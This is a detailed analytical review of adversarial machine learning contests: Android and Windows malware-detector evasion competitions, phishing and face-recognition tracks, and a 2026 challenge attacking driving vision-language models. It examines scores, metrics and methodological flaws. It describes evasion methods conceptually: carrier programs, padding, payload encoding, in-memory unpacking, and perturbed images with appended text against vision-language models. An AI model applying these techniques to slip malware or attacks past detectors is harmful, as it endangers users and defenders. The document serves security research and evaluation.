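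| DREBIN (baseline) | 18 | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

The detection rate after 100 feature changes decided the feature track. DeepTrust caught 249 malicious apps, 266% more than SecSVM's 68, but missed 1,001, or four-fifths of the malware. It had missed 271 of these before the attack and missed the other 730 only after the attack modified them.

Both descriptions are accurate. A researcher looking for a promising defence would care that DeepTrust beat the next best by 181 apps, which is far too many to explain by luck in the choice of test apps. Someone who has to protect phones would care more about the 1,001. The percentage gain also looks large partly because SecSVM's score was so low, and it would be infinite if measured against DREBIN, which caught nothing.

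Without an attack, DREBIN was nearly as good as DeepTrust and raised fewer false alarms. But 25 changes to a list of over a million entries reduced the number of malicious apps it caught from 966 to 6. Outside the contest, Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues also tested XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees. Its detection rate fell similarly, from 73.4% to 0.2%.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the detectors ran at different false positive rates. DeepTrust's team tuned its thresholds until the detector raised 49 false alarms, one below the limit, whereas SecSVM raised 22. SecSVM would have caught more malware with a lower threshold, though the published results don't show how much more. Second, the field was very small, and every method DeepTrust beat, apart from DREBIN, comes from research co-written by at least one of the contest's organisers. DeepTrust's first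 place is good evidence that it is better than these methods, but weak evidence about how it compares with others.

### How DeepTrust works

Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà built DeepTrust from two neural networks with the same architecture and trained them differently so that they would represent apps in different ways.

The more robust network is called SAdvNet. During training, a program finds the entries in an app's list that would most increase the network's error if changed, changes up to 100 of them and trains the network on the result. It does this ten times for each batch of apps. To discourage overconfidence, the team also averaged the true label (1 for malicious, 0 for harmless) with the estimate of a random forest, a simpler kind of model. If the random forest gives a malicious app 0.6, for example, SAdvNet is trained to output 0.8.

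The other network, wAdvNet, had milder training, with up to 75 changes, two passes per batch and ordinary labels. It is easier to fool but raises fewer false alarms. DeepTrust uses the two in sequence:

1. If SAdvNet's score is at least 0.78, the app is malicious.
2. Otherwise wAdvNet scores the app, and a score of at least 0.5 means that it is malicious.
3. If wAdvNet's score is lower, an anomaly detector trained on harmless apps decides whether to accept the "benign" verdict. If it doesn't, the decision goes back to SAdvNet, this time with a threshold of 0.5.

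A more common way to combine models is to average their scores. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that averaging helps the attacker, who can gradually lower the average without fooling each model. DeepTrust instead runs its two networks in sequence, so an app has to get past both.

They tested the idea by pairing an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one. After 25 changes, the ordinary network alone caught 15.3% of malware, and the adversarially trained network alone caught 31.4%. Averaging the two caught 21.3%, while the sequence caught 40.1%. After 100 changes, the sequence caught 10.6%, barely more than the 10.0% caught by the adversarially trained network alone.

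This experiment is less convincing than it looks because the team did not hold the false positive rate constant. The sequence raised 83 false alarms, the adversarially trained network 53 and the average 26. In the version tested here, the sequence flags every app that either network would flag, so it is bound to catch more malware and also flag more harmless apps. For one other pair, the published figures show the sequence catching less unaltered malware than one of its networks does alone, which this rule should make impossible if the networks are the same.

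The contest version gives stronger evidence for using the full sequence. SAdvNet alone raised 85 false alarms, too many to qualify, and caught 12.4% of malware after 100 changes. The full sequence raised 49 false alarms and caught 19.9%. After 25 changes, however, SAdvNet alone caught slightly more malware than the sequence, 47.0% compared with 43.3%.

### Would the lead survive an attack built for DeepTrust?

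Part of DeepTrust's score may come from giving the attack program misleading feedback. The program is guided by a single malware score, which in DeepTrust can come from either network. Suppose an altered app scores 0.80 with SAdvNet and 0.95 with wAdvNet. SAdvNet's score is above 0.78, so the program receives 0.80. If a further change lowers SAdvNet's score to 0.77, the app passes the first step, but the decision moves to wAdvNet and the program receives 0.95. Because the score it receives has risen, the program tends to discard the change that helped.

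Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues present this unpredictability as a strength, but it resembles defences that stall an attack without removing the underlying weakness, many of which adaptive attacks have defeated. DeepTrust's code is public, so an attacker could read it and track progress against the two networks separately, and the jumps in the score would no longer matter.

Some of the protection would remain, because an app can pass as benign only if wAdvNet scores it below 0.5. DeepTrust is therefore at least as hard to fool as wAdvNet alone. But wAdvNet alone caught only 4.3% of malware after 100 changes, and a better attack might reduce that too. DeepTrust's true detection rate against the best attack with 100 changes is between wAdvNet's, which is at most 4.3%, and the 19.9% from the contest.

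The team also tuned DeepTrust against the contest's own attack. To choose the settings for adversarial training, they maximised

J = max(0, (TNR − 0.95) / 0.05) × (D₀ × D₂₅ × D₅₀ × D₁₀₀)^(1/4)

where TNR is the share of harmless apps that the detector lets through and Dₖ is the detection rate after the attack has made k changes. They calculated it on apps held back from the training data. The formula is well designed. It gives zero to any detector that flags 5% or more of harmless apps, and multiplying the four rates means that a detector that collapses at any one budget gets a poor score. But the budgets and the attack are those of the contest, so J rewards resistance to this one program.

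McFadden and colleagues show how much the choice of attack in training can matter. They hardened some Android detectors by training them on altered apps from their own new attack, and others on altered apps from an older attack. They then tested the detectors against the new attack, with full access to the detectors. It succeeded less than 17% of the time against detectors trained on its own examples, while those trained on the older attack's examples were more than five times as vulnerable. Even training on the new attack's examples became less effective when the attacker could make kinds of changes that the defender had not used in training.

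So far nobody seems to have published an attack designed for DeepTrust. The team's paper reports results only for the contest's two attacks. The two strongest recent studies of attacks on Android detectors, both from 2026, did not include DeepTrust. They included SecSVM, and their results are discouraging for the runner-up.

Scano and colleagues, who include two of the contest's organisers, used the contest's data. Their DREBIN and SecSVM detectors caught the same share of unaltered malware as the contest's baselines. They altered 100 malicious apps that each detector had caught, and got 96% past DREBIN and 95% past SecSVM with at most 40 queries per app. After allowing for altered apps that stopped working, they put the rates at 88% and 87%. The older AdvDroidZero attack reached only 31% and 33% under the same query limit, or 18% and 19% after the same allowance. A contest that used AdvDroidZero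 would have made both baselines look fairly robust. But the new attack could make up to 300 changes to each app, so its results do not show what would happen under the contest's limit of 100.

McFadden and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, to train an attacker against a substitute detector, then ran it against the real target. The target returned only "benign" or "malicious", without a score. When the substitute was of the same type as the target, the attack got 98.2% of malware past SecSVM, with a limit of 20 queries per app. The average across all seven detectors was 96.6%. When they varied the substitute's type, features and training period as well, the average fell to 78.8%. These rates cover only malware that every detector had caught before the attack. This kind of attack would be a natural test for DeepTrust because it never uses the target's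 score, so DeepTrust's misleading jumps would not affect it.

### The app-file track

DeepTrust's result looks best in the app-file track, at 77.7%, where the attack reduced the number of malicious apps it caught from 979 to 971. DeepTrust was not an official entrant in this track, and the team ran the test for comparison. C-PCT had the best official result, 35.8%, though it had caught the least malware of any entry before the attack. The introduction to the DeepTrust paper gives DeepTrust's advantage in this track as up to 217%, but the paper's results show 117%.

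The app-file attack's almost complete failure against DeepTrust deserves some suspicion, especially since the feature-space attack got 730 apps past the same detector. The feature-space program is supposed to make only changes that a real app could survive, so the two attacks should have broadly similar options. They had similar effects on the simple weighted-sum detectors. SecSVM caught 5.4% of apps under the feature-space attack and 11.7% under the app-file attack, and DREBIN caught 0% and 3.8%. The gap was much larger for the two neural-network detectors, at 19.9% and 77.7% for DeepTrust and 0.2% and 35.8% for C-PCT. This is possibly because the app-file program has to build a whole app for each attempt, so it can't search long enough to find what works against a neural network. In that case, DeepTrust's 77.7% is due more to a weak search than to a strong detector. A longer search on a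 sample of the 971 apps would help to settle the question.

### Drift and Area Under Time

In the drift track, teams train a detector once and run it on four batches of newer apps. Each batch has nine harmless apps for every malicious one. ELSA gives the batch size as 12,500 apps, but Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues give it as 25,000.

The score for each batch is F1, which combines missed malware and false alarms in one number:

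F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

A detector that catches 78 of 100 malicious apps and wrongly flags 9 of 900 harmless ones has an F1 of 156/187, or about 0.83. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1.

Area Under Time (AUT) summarises the F1 scores over the whole period. It comes from TESSERACT, a 2019 method for testing malware detectors on apps newer than their training data. If one plots F1 against time and joins the points with straight lines, AUT is the area under the line divided by the length of the period. For four equally spaced rounds, this is the average of three neighbouring pairs:

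AUT = [(F₁ + F₂)/2 + (F₂ + F₃)/2 + (F₃ + F₄)/2] / 3

Suppose a detector scores 0.90, 0.84, 0.76 and 0.66 in the four rounds. The averages of the neighbouring pairs are 0.87, 0.80 and 0.71, and the AUT is the mean of these averages, 0.793. Each of the two middle rounds counts twice as much as the first or last.

A detector that scored 0.793 in every round would have the same AUT. A company that updates its detector every few months would do better with the one that starts at 0.90, while the steady one would be safer for a phone that rarely gets updates. The published results don't include the scores for individual rounds, so readers can't tell the two kinds of detector apart.

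The plain DREBIN baseline won this track with an AUT of 0.793, followed by DeepTrust with 0.782 and SecSVM with 0.771. The gap between the top two is hard to interpret without the predictions for individual apps. Still, such a small gap suggests that DeepTrust's resistance to attack did not reduce its performance on newer apps by much.

The methods designed to handle change over time did worse. SVM-CB, which is designed to counter drift, scored 0.760, and C-PCT came last with 0.616. The test was arguably unfair to C-PCT, because the contest supplies no new apps and C-PCT is meant to help a detector learn from new apps without misclassifying ones it previously got right.

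That is also the main difference between this track and ordinary practice, where companies retrain their detectors. *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) uses the contest's training data for a more realistic test. It tests the detector on each month's apps in turn, then updates it with labels for only a limited share of them.

However, McFadden and colleagues found that updating hardened detectors with new apps restored the accuracy they had lost to drift but made them easier to fool. Adding freshly altered malware to each update avoided the problem. The contest could not have revealed this because it tests attacks and drift in separate tracks and never updates the detectors.

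ELSA planned regular rounds of the contest, each with new test apps. There is no sign so far of a second round at SaTML. SaTML's *Competitions* lists four contests for 2026, on AI models in space operations, hidden backdoors in language models, attacks on AI agents, and databases that protect privacy.

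## Live attackers against submitted defences: the Windows malware contests

The Android contest doesn't show how well its winner would do against people who can switch methods when one fails. The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition (MLSEC) tested Windows malware detectors against human attackers in 2019, 2020 and 2021. Its results are harder to interpret than those from a fixed attack program, because they depend on who took part, what the attackers already knew about the targets and whether the organisers' checks worked.

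Hyrum Anderson, then at the security company Endgame, had the idea for the contest in 2018 and suggested it to Zoltan Balazs, who was testing antivirus products at MRG Effitas. Balazs describes this in MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*. Anderson later moved to Microsoft and Balazs to CUJO AI, and they took the contest with them. Microsoft justified its sponsorship partly by citing a survey in which 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems.

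### The rules

Contestants received 50 real malicious Windows programs and altered them. An altered file earned one point for each detector that classified it as harmless, so the maximum was 150 points with three detectors and 300 with six.

The file also had to keep working. The organisers ran it in a sandbox and recorded what it did, such as which files it created and which addresses it contacted. The points counted only if this behaviour matched the original file's. Without this check, a contestant could have earned points by breaking the malware.

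From 2020, outside teams could also submit detectors. To qualify, a detector had to keep false positives to 1% or less, miss no more than 10% of malware and respond within five seconds, on files chosen by the organisers. The time limit ruled out slow, thorough analysis. The qualifying detector with the fewest evasions won.

Attackers sent their files to these detectors online and got back only "malicious" or "harmless". The highest score won, and a tie went to the contestant who used fewer queries. Real intruders also have reason to limit their attempts, since each failure may alert someone. In CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020), Balazs recalls that contestants became noticeably more cautious about submitting files.

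The threat model favours the defenders in one respect, because contestants had only compiled programs to work with. Real malware authors more often change the source code or how they compile it, as Elastic acknowledged when it announced the first edition.

| Year | Target detectors | Registered | Beat at least one detector | Top score | Winner's queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3 chosen by the organisers | about 70 | 11 | 150 of 150 | not scored |
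| 2020 | 2 submitted, 1 baseline | about 60 | 5 | 150 of 150 | 741 |
| 2021 | 6 submitted | more than 120 | at least 10 | 196 of 300 | 600 |

### 2019: three open models

The first contest had no defenders, so Endgame supplied three detectors trained on EMBER, a public data set of 1.1 million Windows files. Contestants could read the models in full. The first, MalConv, is a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. The second was a version of MalConv without negative weights, so it counts only signs that a file is malicious, and harmless-looking content cannot offset them. The third, a LightGBM model, combines many decision trees and uses features such as the file's size, its header and the libraries it calls.

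A team from the Brazilian university UFPR tested each model's weaknesses before attacking. *Shallow Security* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2019) reports that adding random data to the files fooled the original MalConv fairly often but hardly affected LightGBM. Adding large amounts of text from harmless programs fooled all three models, including the version of MalConv that was supposed to ignore such content. LightGBM had also learned to associate compression with malware. It caught 67% of the files in one sample of uncompressed malware, and 88% after the team compressed them.

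Hiding each malicious program inside a new, ordinary-looking carrier program and padding the result with harmless content eventually beat all three models on all 50 files. In one example, the models' average confidence went from 92% that the original file was malicious to 93% that the altered file was harmless.

William Fleshman was the first to reach 150 points, on 28 August 2019, a few hours before another contestant did. MRG Effitas, which ran the platform, counted 11 contestants who beat at least one model. Microsoft (2020) wrote that dozens of researchers had achieved high scores, which is hard to reconcile with that count.

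A perfect score against these models doesn't show that a usable detector would be equally easy to fool. Ceschin and colleagues found that, with thresholds low enough to catch all 50 original files, MalConv flagged 71% of the programs on a clean Windows installation and the version without negative weights flagged 88%. At a practical threshold, these two models would be, if anything, easier to evade, but they would also have missed some of the 50 files without any alteration. LightGBM flagged none of the clean programs, so its evasion is the most informative of the three.

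### 2020: PEberus and the hidden payload

Only two teams submitted a valid defence in 2020. Balazs had hoped for more, but noted that entrants had to hand over a working product of a kind that companies sell. The organisers added the LightGBM model as a baseline. They picked 50 malicious files that all three detectors caught, so every evasion in the results was due to an alteration to the file.

The UFPR team entered one of the two defences. It first considered a detector trained on malware collected in Brazil. The detector had an F1 score of almost 98% in earlier research, but *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware* (Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues, 2020) reports that it did badly on the previous year's contest files. After the team retrained it on EMBER, it did badly on Brazilian malware.

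The other defence, PEberus, won. Erwin Quiring, Konrad Rieck and three colleagues at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany built it and described it in *Against All Odds* (2020). It has three layers:

1. The first layer deals with the "semantic gap", the difference between what a detector reads in a file and what Windows does with it. Windows runs a program in the same way whether or not someone has added useless data to the end, but a detector may take that data as evidence. The layer is meant to stop attackers from exploiting such differences.
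2. The second layer consists of several classification models of different kinds, because an alteration that fools one kind may not fool another.
3. The third layer is stateful, meaning that it takes earlier queries into account. Attackers who see only verdicts have to work by trial and error, so they tend to send many variants of the same file. A detector that judges every file separately can't notice this.

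The UFPR team's attack shows how much these layers achieved. The team first tried padding, which had worked the year before. Padding got 36 of the 50 files past the baseline and 8 past the team's own detector, but none past PEberus. Carrier programs then got all 50 files past the baseline. The team's own detector judged files largely by the library functions they used, so the team made its carriers' library functions resemble those of a harmless Windows program, and all 50 files got past that detector too. By then, 21 had also got past PEberus.

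The carriers were nearly identical except for the malware inside, so the team guessed that PEberus was recognising parts of the hidden programs. The team encoded these programs so that their contents no longer looked like a program, and the remaining files got past PEberus. Some of the altered files also evaded commercial antivirus engines.

All three of PEberus's layers examine a file without running it, which is probably why hiding the payload worked. A semantic-gap check can discount useless data, but an encoded payload isn't useless, since the carrier unpacks and starts it. Several classification models are little better than one if they all analyse only the harmless-looking carrier. Keeping a record of earlier files helps only if the detector can recognise a suspicious feature they share. A detector could try to find and decode hidden programs, but SECRET (2020), the UFPR team's research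 group, thought this would take longer than the five seconds allowed. The group suggested separate categories for fast detectors and thorough ones.

The published evasion rates were 23% for PEberus, 58% for UFPR's detector and 94% for the baseline. But the best attacker, the UFPR team, got all 50 files past all three detectors, so each detector's worst-case evasion rate was 100%.

The average also depended heavily on that one team. SECRET counted 65 evasions of PEberus in the contest, and the UFPR team must have produced at least 50 of them to get its perfect score, so everyone else together produced at most 15. If the team had not entered, PEberus would have looked almost unbeatable even though it had the same weakness.

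The attackers also did not know the three targets equally well. The baseline was public, and UFPR's detector was new to everyone except the UFPR team, which was also the strongest attacker. Only PEberus was unfamiliar to all the attackers named in the published accounts. Some of its lead may therefore reflect secrecy, but padding failed completely against it, which suggests that the design helped too.

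### How broken files changed the winner

On 6 September 2020 the UFPR team uploaded the last of its files and reached the maximum of 150 points. It led until the final hours, when Ryan Reeves matched its score with fewer queries. Under the tie-break rule, the organisers concluded that Reeves had won.

The rules required winners to publish their methods. When Reeves sent in his, Balazs was surprised by how simple they were. He then discovered that for the last five days of the contest the system had accepted every file as working, even files that crashed. Balazs had introduced the fault while fixing a smaller one. After the organisers corrected the scores, the UFPR team was first, and the contestants accepted the change.

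The fault affected lower ranks too. In Embrace The Red's *Participating in the Microsoft Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition*, another contestant describes finishing third with 84 points after a late round of submissions. He says the organisers then told him that inflated scores had been corrected and he was now second. The final table published by Ceschin and colleagues gives the runner-up only 47 points.

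Validation had already been a problem in 2019, when the system rejected some working files and accepted some broken ones. Balazs made about 60 changes to the code in three weeks. Some contestants believed for days that they had a perfect score, and the organisers reset the scoreboard several times.

The detectors look weaker than they are if the sandbox accepts broken files, and stronger if it rejects working ones. Wrongly rejecting files also wastes contestants' effort. Comparing traces is difficult even without programming errors, because malware often behaves a little differently each time it runs. SECRET (2021) suggested that the organisers award partial points according to how much of the original behaviour a file reproduces.

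The 2020 error was discovered only because a winner had to explain his work, and it might never have been found if the contest had published scores without methods.

### 2021: no perfect score

In 2021, six submitted detectors qualified, and for the first time no contestant got every file past all of them. The UFPR team won again with 196 of a possible 300 points. According to CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021), the top contestants got between 25 and 32 of the 50 files past every detector.

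Stricter rules may explain some of the defenders' apparent progress. The organisers banned the method that had won in 2020, in which a carrier program writes the original malware to disk and runs it. They argued that ordinary antivirus software would catch the original as soon as it reached the disk. SECRET accepted the argument but disliked the rule, since real attackers use whatever is easiest. Before noticing the ban, the team had adapted its old carrier and found that it evaded all six detectors on the first attempt.

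The team then switched to carriers that unpack the malware only in memory. Some of the 50 programs could not run that way, for example because they start a second copy of themselves from disk. The files were also more varied than before, with installers and several program formats, which made it harder to automate one method for all of them. The lack of a perfect score is therefore weak evidence that detectors had improved since 2020.

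The UFPR team also won the defenders' contest. Its approach came from an experiment after the 2020 edition. When the team added 594 attack files from 2019 to its detector's training data, the detector caught all of the team's own 2020 attack files, compared with none before. But the detector's false positive rate on the programs in a clean Windows installation rose from 0.1% to 78.54%. The attack files resembled harmless programs so closely that the detector could not learn to catch them without also flagging harmless programs.

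For 2021 the team used the 50 attack files from 2020 instead, and tuned the threshold to catch as much as possible. The new detector had a false positive rate of 2.57% on clean Windows programs, which is above the contest's limit, yet it passed the organisers' test. SECRET found that the detector flagged almost everything in other collections of harmless software. Researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky, who took part as attackers, noticed the same thing when they sent it ordinary applications.

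A detector that flags most harmless software is very hard to evade but useless on a real computer. SECRET acknowledged that the contest sometimes rewards overfitting. The organisers meant the 1% limit to prevent this, but their set of harmless files was too narrow. Kaspersky suspected that contestants and organisers had both relied on EMBER. SECRET proposed letting attackers submit harmless files too and score points when a detector wrongly flags them, which would have exposed the weakness during the contest.

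### Comparing 23% with 0.2%

CUJO AI announced that the best detectors of 2021 had let through less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 malware submissions. This figure is not directly comparable with PEberus's 23% evasion rate from the year before, because the two percentages are shares of different things.

The 23% is a share of successful attack files that had passed the sandbox check, so the denominator excludes failed attempts. SECRET reports 65 evasions of PEberus, 165 of its own detector and 270 of the baseline. These counts round to 23%, 58% and 94% of the total only if that total was 286 files.

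The 2021 figure counts attempts, most of which failed. SECRET's unofficial table lists 86,860 queries by ten contestants and 162 evasions of the winning detector, an evasion rate of 0.19%. One contestant made 55,701 of these queries, nearly two-thirds, and scored only 114 points. Without those queries, the 162 evasions would be 0.52% of the rest, so an unsuccessful attacker who keeps trying lowers the measured evasion rate for every defence.

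It is also doubtful that each detector received almost 90,000 files. CUJO AI describes the winner's 600 queries as spread over six models, which is exactly enough to send 50 files to six detectors twice. Kaspersky mentions that sending ten pages to seven detectors in the phishing track took 70 queries. If a query means one file tested by one detector, each detector received only about 14,500 files in 2021, and the winner's evasion rate was about 1.1%. The 2020 numbers fit this way of counting too, as the third-placed team used 150 queries, the number needed to send 50 files to three detectors once.

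The table applies several denominators to both winners. The last row assumes that queries were spread evenly over the detectors.

| Evasions as a share of | PEberus, 2020 | UFPR's detector, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful files that passed the sandbox check | 65 of 286 (23%) | not published |
| All evasions of any detector | 65 of 500 (13%) | 162 of 3,874 (4.2%) |
| All queries in the contest | 65 of 5,654 (1.1%) | 162 of 86,860 (0.19%) |
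| Queries to this detector (estimated) | 65 of about 1,885 (3.4%) | 162 of about 14,500 (1.1%) |

Even within a row, the comparison is weak evidence of which detector was better. The share of all evasions depends on how many other detectors took part and how weak they were. In 2021 the weakest accounted for 1,840 of the 3,874 evasions, which lowers every other detector's share. The shares of queries depend on how many hopeless attempts people made. The two contests also used different malware and different rules, and much of the 2021 winner's resistance came from false alarms. Some of its 162 evasions were not real, because the detector repeatedly ran out of memory and froze, and any working file submitted while it was frozen counted as harmless.

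The winner's efficiency is also ambiguous. Ceschin and Botacin (2021), in *All You Need to Know to Win a Cybersecurity Adversarial Machine Learning*, divide 600 queries by 196 evasions to get about three queries per evasion. CUJO AI says the team needed only one query for every two evasions, which makes sense if it counted sending a file to all six detectors as one query.

### Expertise and inside knowledge

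The best attackers were often defenders as well. The UFPR team came first in attack and second in defence in 2020, and won both in 2021, when Alejandro Mosquera came second in both. CUJO AI thought this was because contestants could use their knowledge of their own detectors. The UFPR team's detector flagged files so readily that the team assumed any file able to fool it would fool most of the others. This was largely right, as three of the other five detectors let through every file that had evaded the team's own.

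An attacker can test ideas on a detector locally without using up any queries. UFPR's group also had its own sandbox, where it could check whether a file still worked before submitting it. Black-box access therefore restricted some contestants less than others. Criminals may have a similar advantage against commercial products, which they can buy and study.

Most successful attacks relied on knowing how Windows programs and malware detectors work, and few used the mathematical optimisation that dominates research on image classifiers. PEberus's developers observed this about the 2020 attacks. The UFPR team said the same of its own methods, which malware authors had used against antivirus software for years.

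Kaspersky's team tried both approaches in 2021. It trained its own neural network on EMBER, calculated which changes to a file's features would most reduce the malware score, and altered the files accordingly. This worked well against several models on the team's own computers, but in the contest five of the six detectors still caught the files, and the sixth was so poor that almost any change was enough to evade it. The team then trained a second model on EMBER and measured which properties most influenced its verdicts, assuming that the contest's detectors relied on the same ones. It altered those that could be changed without breaking a file, so that the malware resembled a clean system file. The files would have scored about 180 points, enough for second place, if they had all kept working. Many failed in the contest's sandbox, and the team finished sixth.

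The rules partly explain why optimisation did so badly. A yes-or-no answer gives a search program little information, and the tie-break penalised long searches. One contestant in the malware track did win the bonus prize that Microsoft offered for attacks built on its automated tool, Counterfit. Automated methods have improved since then, and the attacker that McFadden and colleagues trained against Android detectors needed only yes-or-no verdicts and few queries. The MLSEC results show that expertise was enough to beat these detectors, but they are poor evidence that automated attacks would fail against them today.

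### Phishing, faces and the end of the series

In 2021 the organisers added a phishing track, partly to attract people with no experience of malware. Contestants had to alter ten fake web pages to get them past seven detectors while keeping the pages exactly the same on screen. Four contestants got a perfect score, mostly with five to eight queries per evasion. Kaspersky's phishing team won by encoding each page's contents and hiding them among ordinary text, much as the UFPR team had hidden malware inside carriers.

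The 2022 edition dropped both malware tracks, though the organisers wrote in CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2022* (2022) that these might return. They kept the phishing track and stopped the previous year's attacks by training some of its detectors on the page that a browser builds after decoding the contents. The track again used ten pages. Gao, Ampel and Samtani describe taking part in it in *Evading Anti-Phishing Models*.

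In a new face recognition track, contestants had to alter photographs of ten celebrities so that a model would mistake each celebrity for each of the other nine, for a maximum of 90 points. The number of queries was unlimited and no longer affected the ranking. Contestants sent 891,640 requests to the face recognition system, and the organisers had to restart their servers repeatedly.

Optimisation did very well under these rules. According to *MLSec 2022* (2022) by Adversa AI, which ran the track, the winner scored 89.999912 and the runner-up 89.999494. The winner pasted part of the target's face into each photograph, then spent hours on an automated search for a final improvement of 0.0005%. The organisers measured how closely each altered image resembled the original, but did not include this in the score. The contestant whose images were closest to the originals used only a few hundred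 requests and finished fourth.

No edition appears to have run after 2022, and no public contest seems to have replaced the malware tracks. Texas A&M's *CSCE 689*, a course on machine learning for cyber defence, includes a small version in which students attack one another's detectors. The 2025 Android contest accepts detectors from outside teams but tests them with the organisers' own attack programs. The contests that have used live attackers since 2022 target other systems, including vision-language models for driving.

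## Attack contests against driving systems

The newest contest with live attackers took place in spring 2026 as part of a workshop at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Teams altered camera images so that driving vision-language models would give wrong answers about traffic scenes. Several older contests use a driving simulator, and an attack succeeds only if the simulated car does something wrong, such as crashing or leaving its lane. An attack that causes wrong answers can still fail in the simulator, because other software in the car may override the model.

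### The CVPR 2026 challenge

According to AdvML@CV's *The 6th Workshop on Adversarial Machine Learning in Computer Vision*, the workshop's theme was the safety of vision-language agents, which combine vision and language with the ability to act. Zhang and colleagues, who include the contest's organisers, count 54 teams of up to five people. The winning team reports 85 teams, possibly because it includes those that signed up but submitted nothing.

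Each of the two phases used 200 driving scenes. A scene consists of six images, taken at the same moment by cameras facing different directions, and a set of questions about them, such as which objects matter, whether they are moving, whether the car risks a collision and what it should do next. Teams also received the correct answers, so they could aim for particular mistakes. An attacker at the roadside would not know the questions in advance.

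Teams could alter the images and append text to a question, but any change to the question itself earned zero points for that question. There was no fixed budget like the 100 changes in the Android contest. Instead, the score for each question fell as the changes grew:

(100 − correctness) × image similarity × 0.99^(number of added characters)

A language model compared the answer with the correct one and graded its correctness from 0 to 100. Image similarity runs from 0 to 1 and is an average over the six cameras. If the answer gets a correctness grade of 30, the similarity is 0.9 and the team added 20 characters, the score is (100 − 30) × 0.9 × 0.99²⁰, or about 51.5. Without the added text it would be 63. The organisers averaged the scores over the questions in each scene, then over all scenes.

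Under this rule, adding 69 characters of text halves the score. Visible changes to the images can lower it only slightly, because the similarity measure compares the features that a neural network extracts from two images rather than their pixels. The winning team wrote plainly visible strings of characters across all six images and still measured a similarity of about 0.92 in its own tests, so the strings reduced its score by only about 8%.

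In Phase I, from 27 March to 20 April, teams attacked DriveLM-Agent, a publicly known model. The organisers admitted 21 teams to Phase II, which ran from 27 April to 16 May with new scenes. The Phase II score was the average of a team's scores against DriveLM-Agent and against Dolphins, a model that the organisers kept secret. Both are vision-language models built for driving.

### The score for doing nothing

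In Phase II, team_hymeng submitted the original images and questions and scored 36.71. An unaltered submission has a similarity of 1 and no text penalty, so its score is 100 minus the average correctness. The two models therefore averaged about 63 out of 100 for correctness without any attack, and every team got about 37 points for mistakes it had not caused.

The table shows the leading teams and the bottom three of the published top 20. Places in brackets are from before the organisers disqualified two teams for not submitting a technical report.

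| Team | Phase I score | Phase II score | Points above 36.71 | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR-CAS | 52.02 (5th) | 76.63 (1st) | 39.92 | 1 |
| team_tong | 40.87 (18th) | 75.93 (2nd) | 39.22 | 2 |
| team_Xuzhenyu | 56.39 (2nd) | 72.32 (3rd) | 35.61 | disqualified |
| WZBC_AbeLiuXL | 53.92 (4th) | 71.19 (4th) | 34.48 | 3 |
| JNU_AdvML | 56.13 (3rd) | 69.26 (5th) | 32.55 | 4 |
| team_hymeng | 56.81 (1st) | 60.63 (6th) | 23.92 | 5 |
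| team_vibe | not in top 20 | 37.01 (18th) | 0.30 | 16 |
| 我不会CV | 45.61 (9th) | 36.99 (19th) | 0.28 | 17 |
| team_tianyuan | not in top 20 | 36.63 (20th) | −0.08 | 18 |

The teams in eighteenth, nineteenth and twentieth place each have nearly half the winner's score, although their attacks had no measurable effect. Zhang and colleagues note that the same submission can get slightly different scores when the models and the grader run again, so differences of a few tenths of a point are not meaningful. They do not say how large this variation is, and the winner's lead of 0.70 points over team_tong may also be due to chance.

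The winner's attack was effective. If the similarity in the official test was about 0.92, as in the team's own tests, a score of 76.63 means that average correctness fell from about 63 to about 17.

The organisers did not publish a Phase I score for unaltered inputs. In an earlier study by three of them, *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, ChatGPT graded DriveLM's answers, which averaged 66.60 without an attack. If the contest's scenes and grader were similar, unaltered inputs would have scored about 33 points in Phase I, about 23 points below the best team's 56.81.

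### What the change in ranks says about transfer

The team ranked first in Phase I finished fifth, and the team ranked eighteenth finished second. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a strong attack on a known model may not keep its rank when a hidden model is added to the test. This is very plausible because transfer rates vary widely, but the changes in rank are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

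One reason is that teams changed their attacks between the phases, most clearly team_tong. Its first entry in Phase II used much the same method as in Phase I and scored 45.90. For its second entry, the team doubled the permitted change to each pixel, ran the search for longer and added several techniques that stop an attack from depending on the quirks of one model. That entry scored 59.67, and three more rounds of improvement raised the score to 75.93. Some of these steps would probably have raised the score against DriveLM-Agent too, so the team's climb of 16 places reflects a stronger attack overall as well as better transfer.

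It is also unclear why team_hymeng lost its lead between the phases. Its score rose by 3.82 points, but others improved much more. Over-specialisation on DriveLM-Agent is an unlikely explanation, because the team did not use that model's internals to design its final attack.

The published scores also combine the two models, so they don't show how well any attack worked against Dolphins alone. For the winner, the average of 76.63 gives a rough minimum. Its score against DriveLM-Agent cannot have been above 100, so it must have scored at least 53 against Dolphins. If doing nothing earned about 33 points against DriveLM-Agent, it must have earned about 40 against Dolphins, because the average was 36.71. On these assumptions, the winning attack added at least about 13 points against Dolphins, a model that the team could not identify.

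Poor transfer can't fully explain the weakest results either. The team that placed ninth in Phase I with 45.61 points scored only 36.99 in Phase II, although half of the Phase II score still came from the known model, DriveLM-Agent. An attack that still worked on DriveLM-Agent and failed only on Dolphins should have scored clearly above 36.71. Perhaps the team submitted only a weak attack in the second phase.

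Better evidence of over-specialisation comes from team_tong's own tests. Two versions of its attack scored 84.23 and 86.58 in local tests against a copy of the known model, but 62.37 and 75.93 in the contest, so the difference between them grew from about 2 points to nearly 14. The weaker version put more emphasis on one type of question, which the team believes tied it too closely to the known model. But the team's grading also differed from the official grading, which may account for part of the gap.

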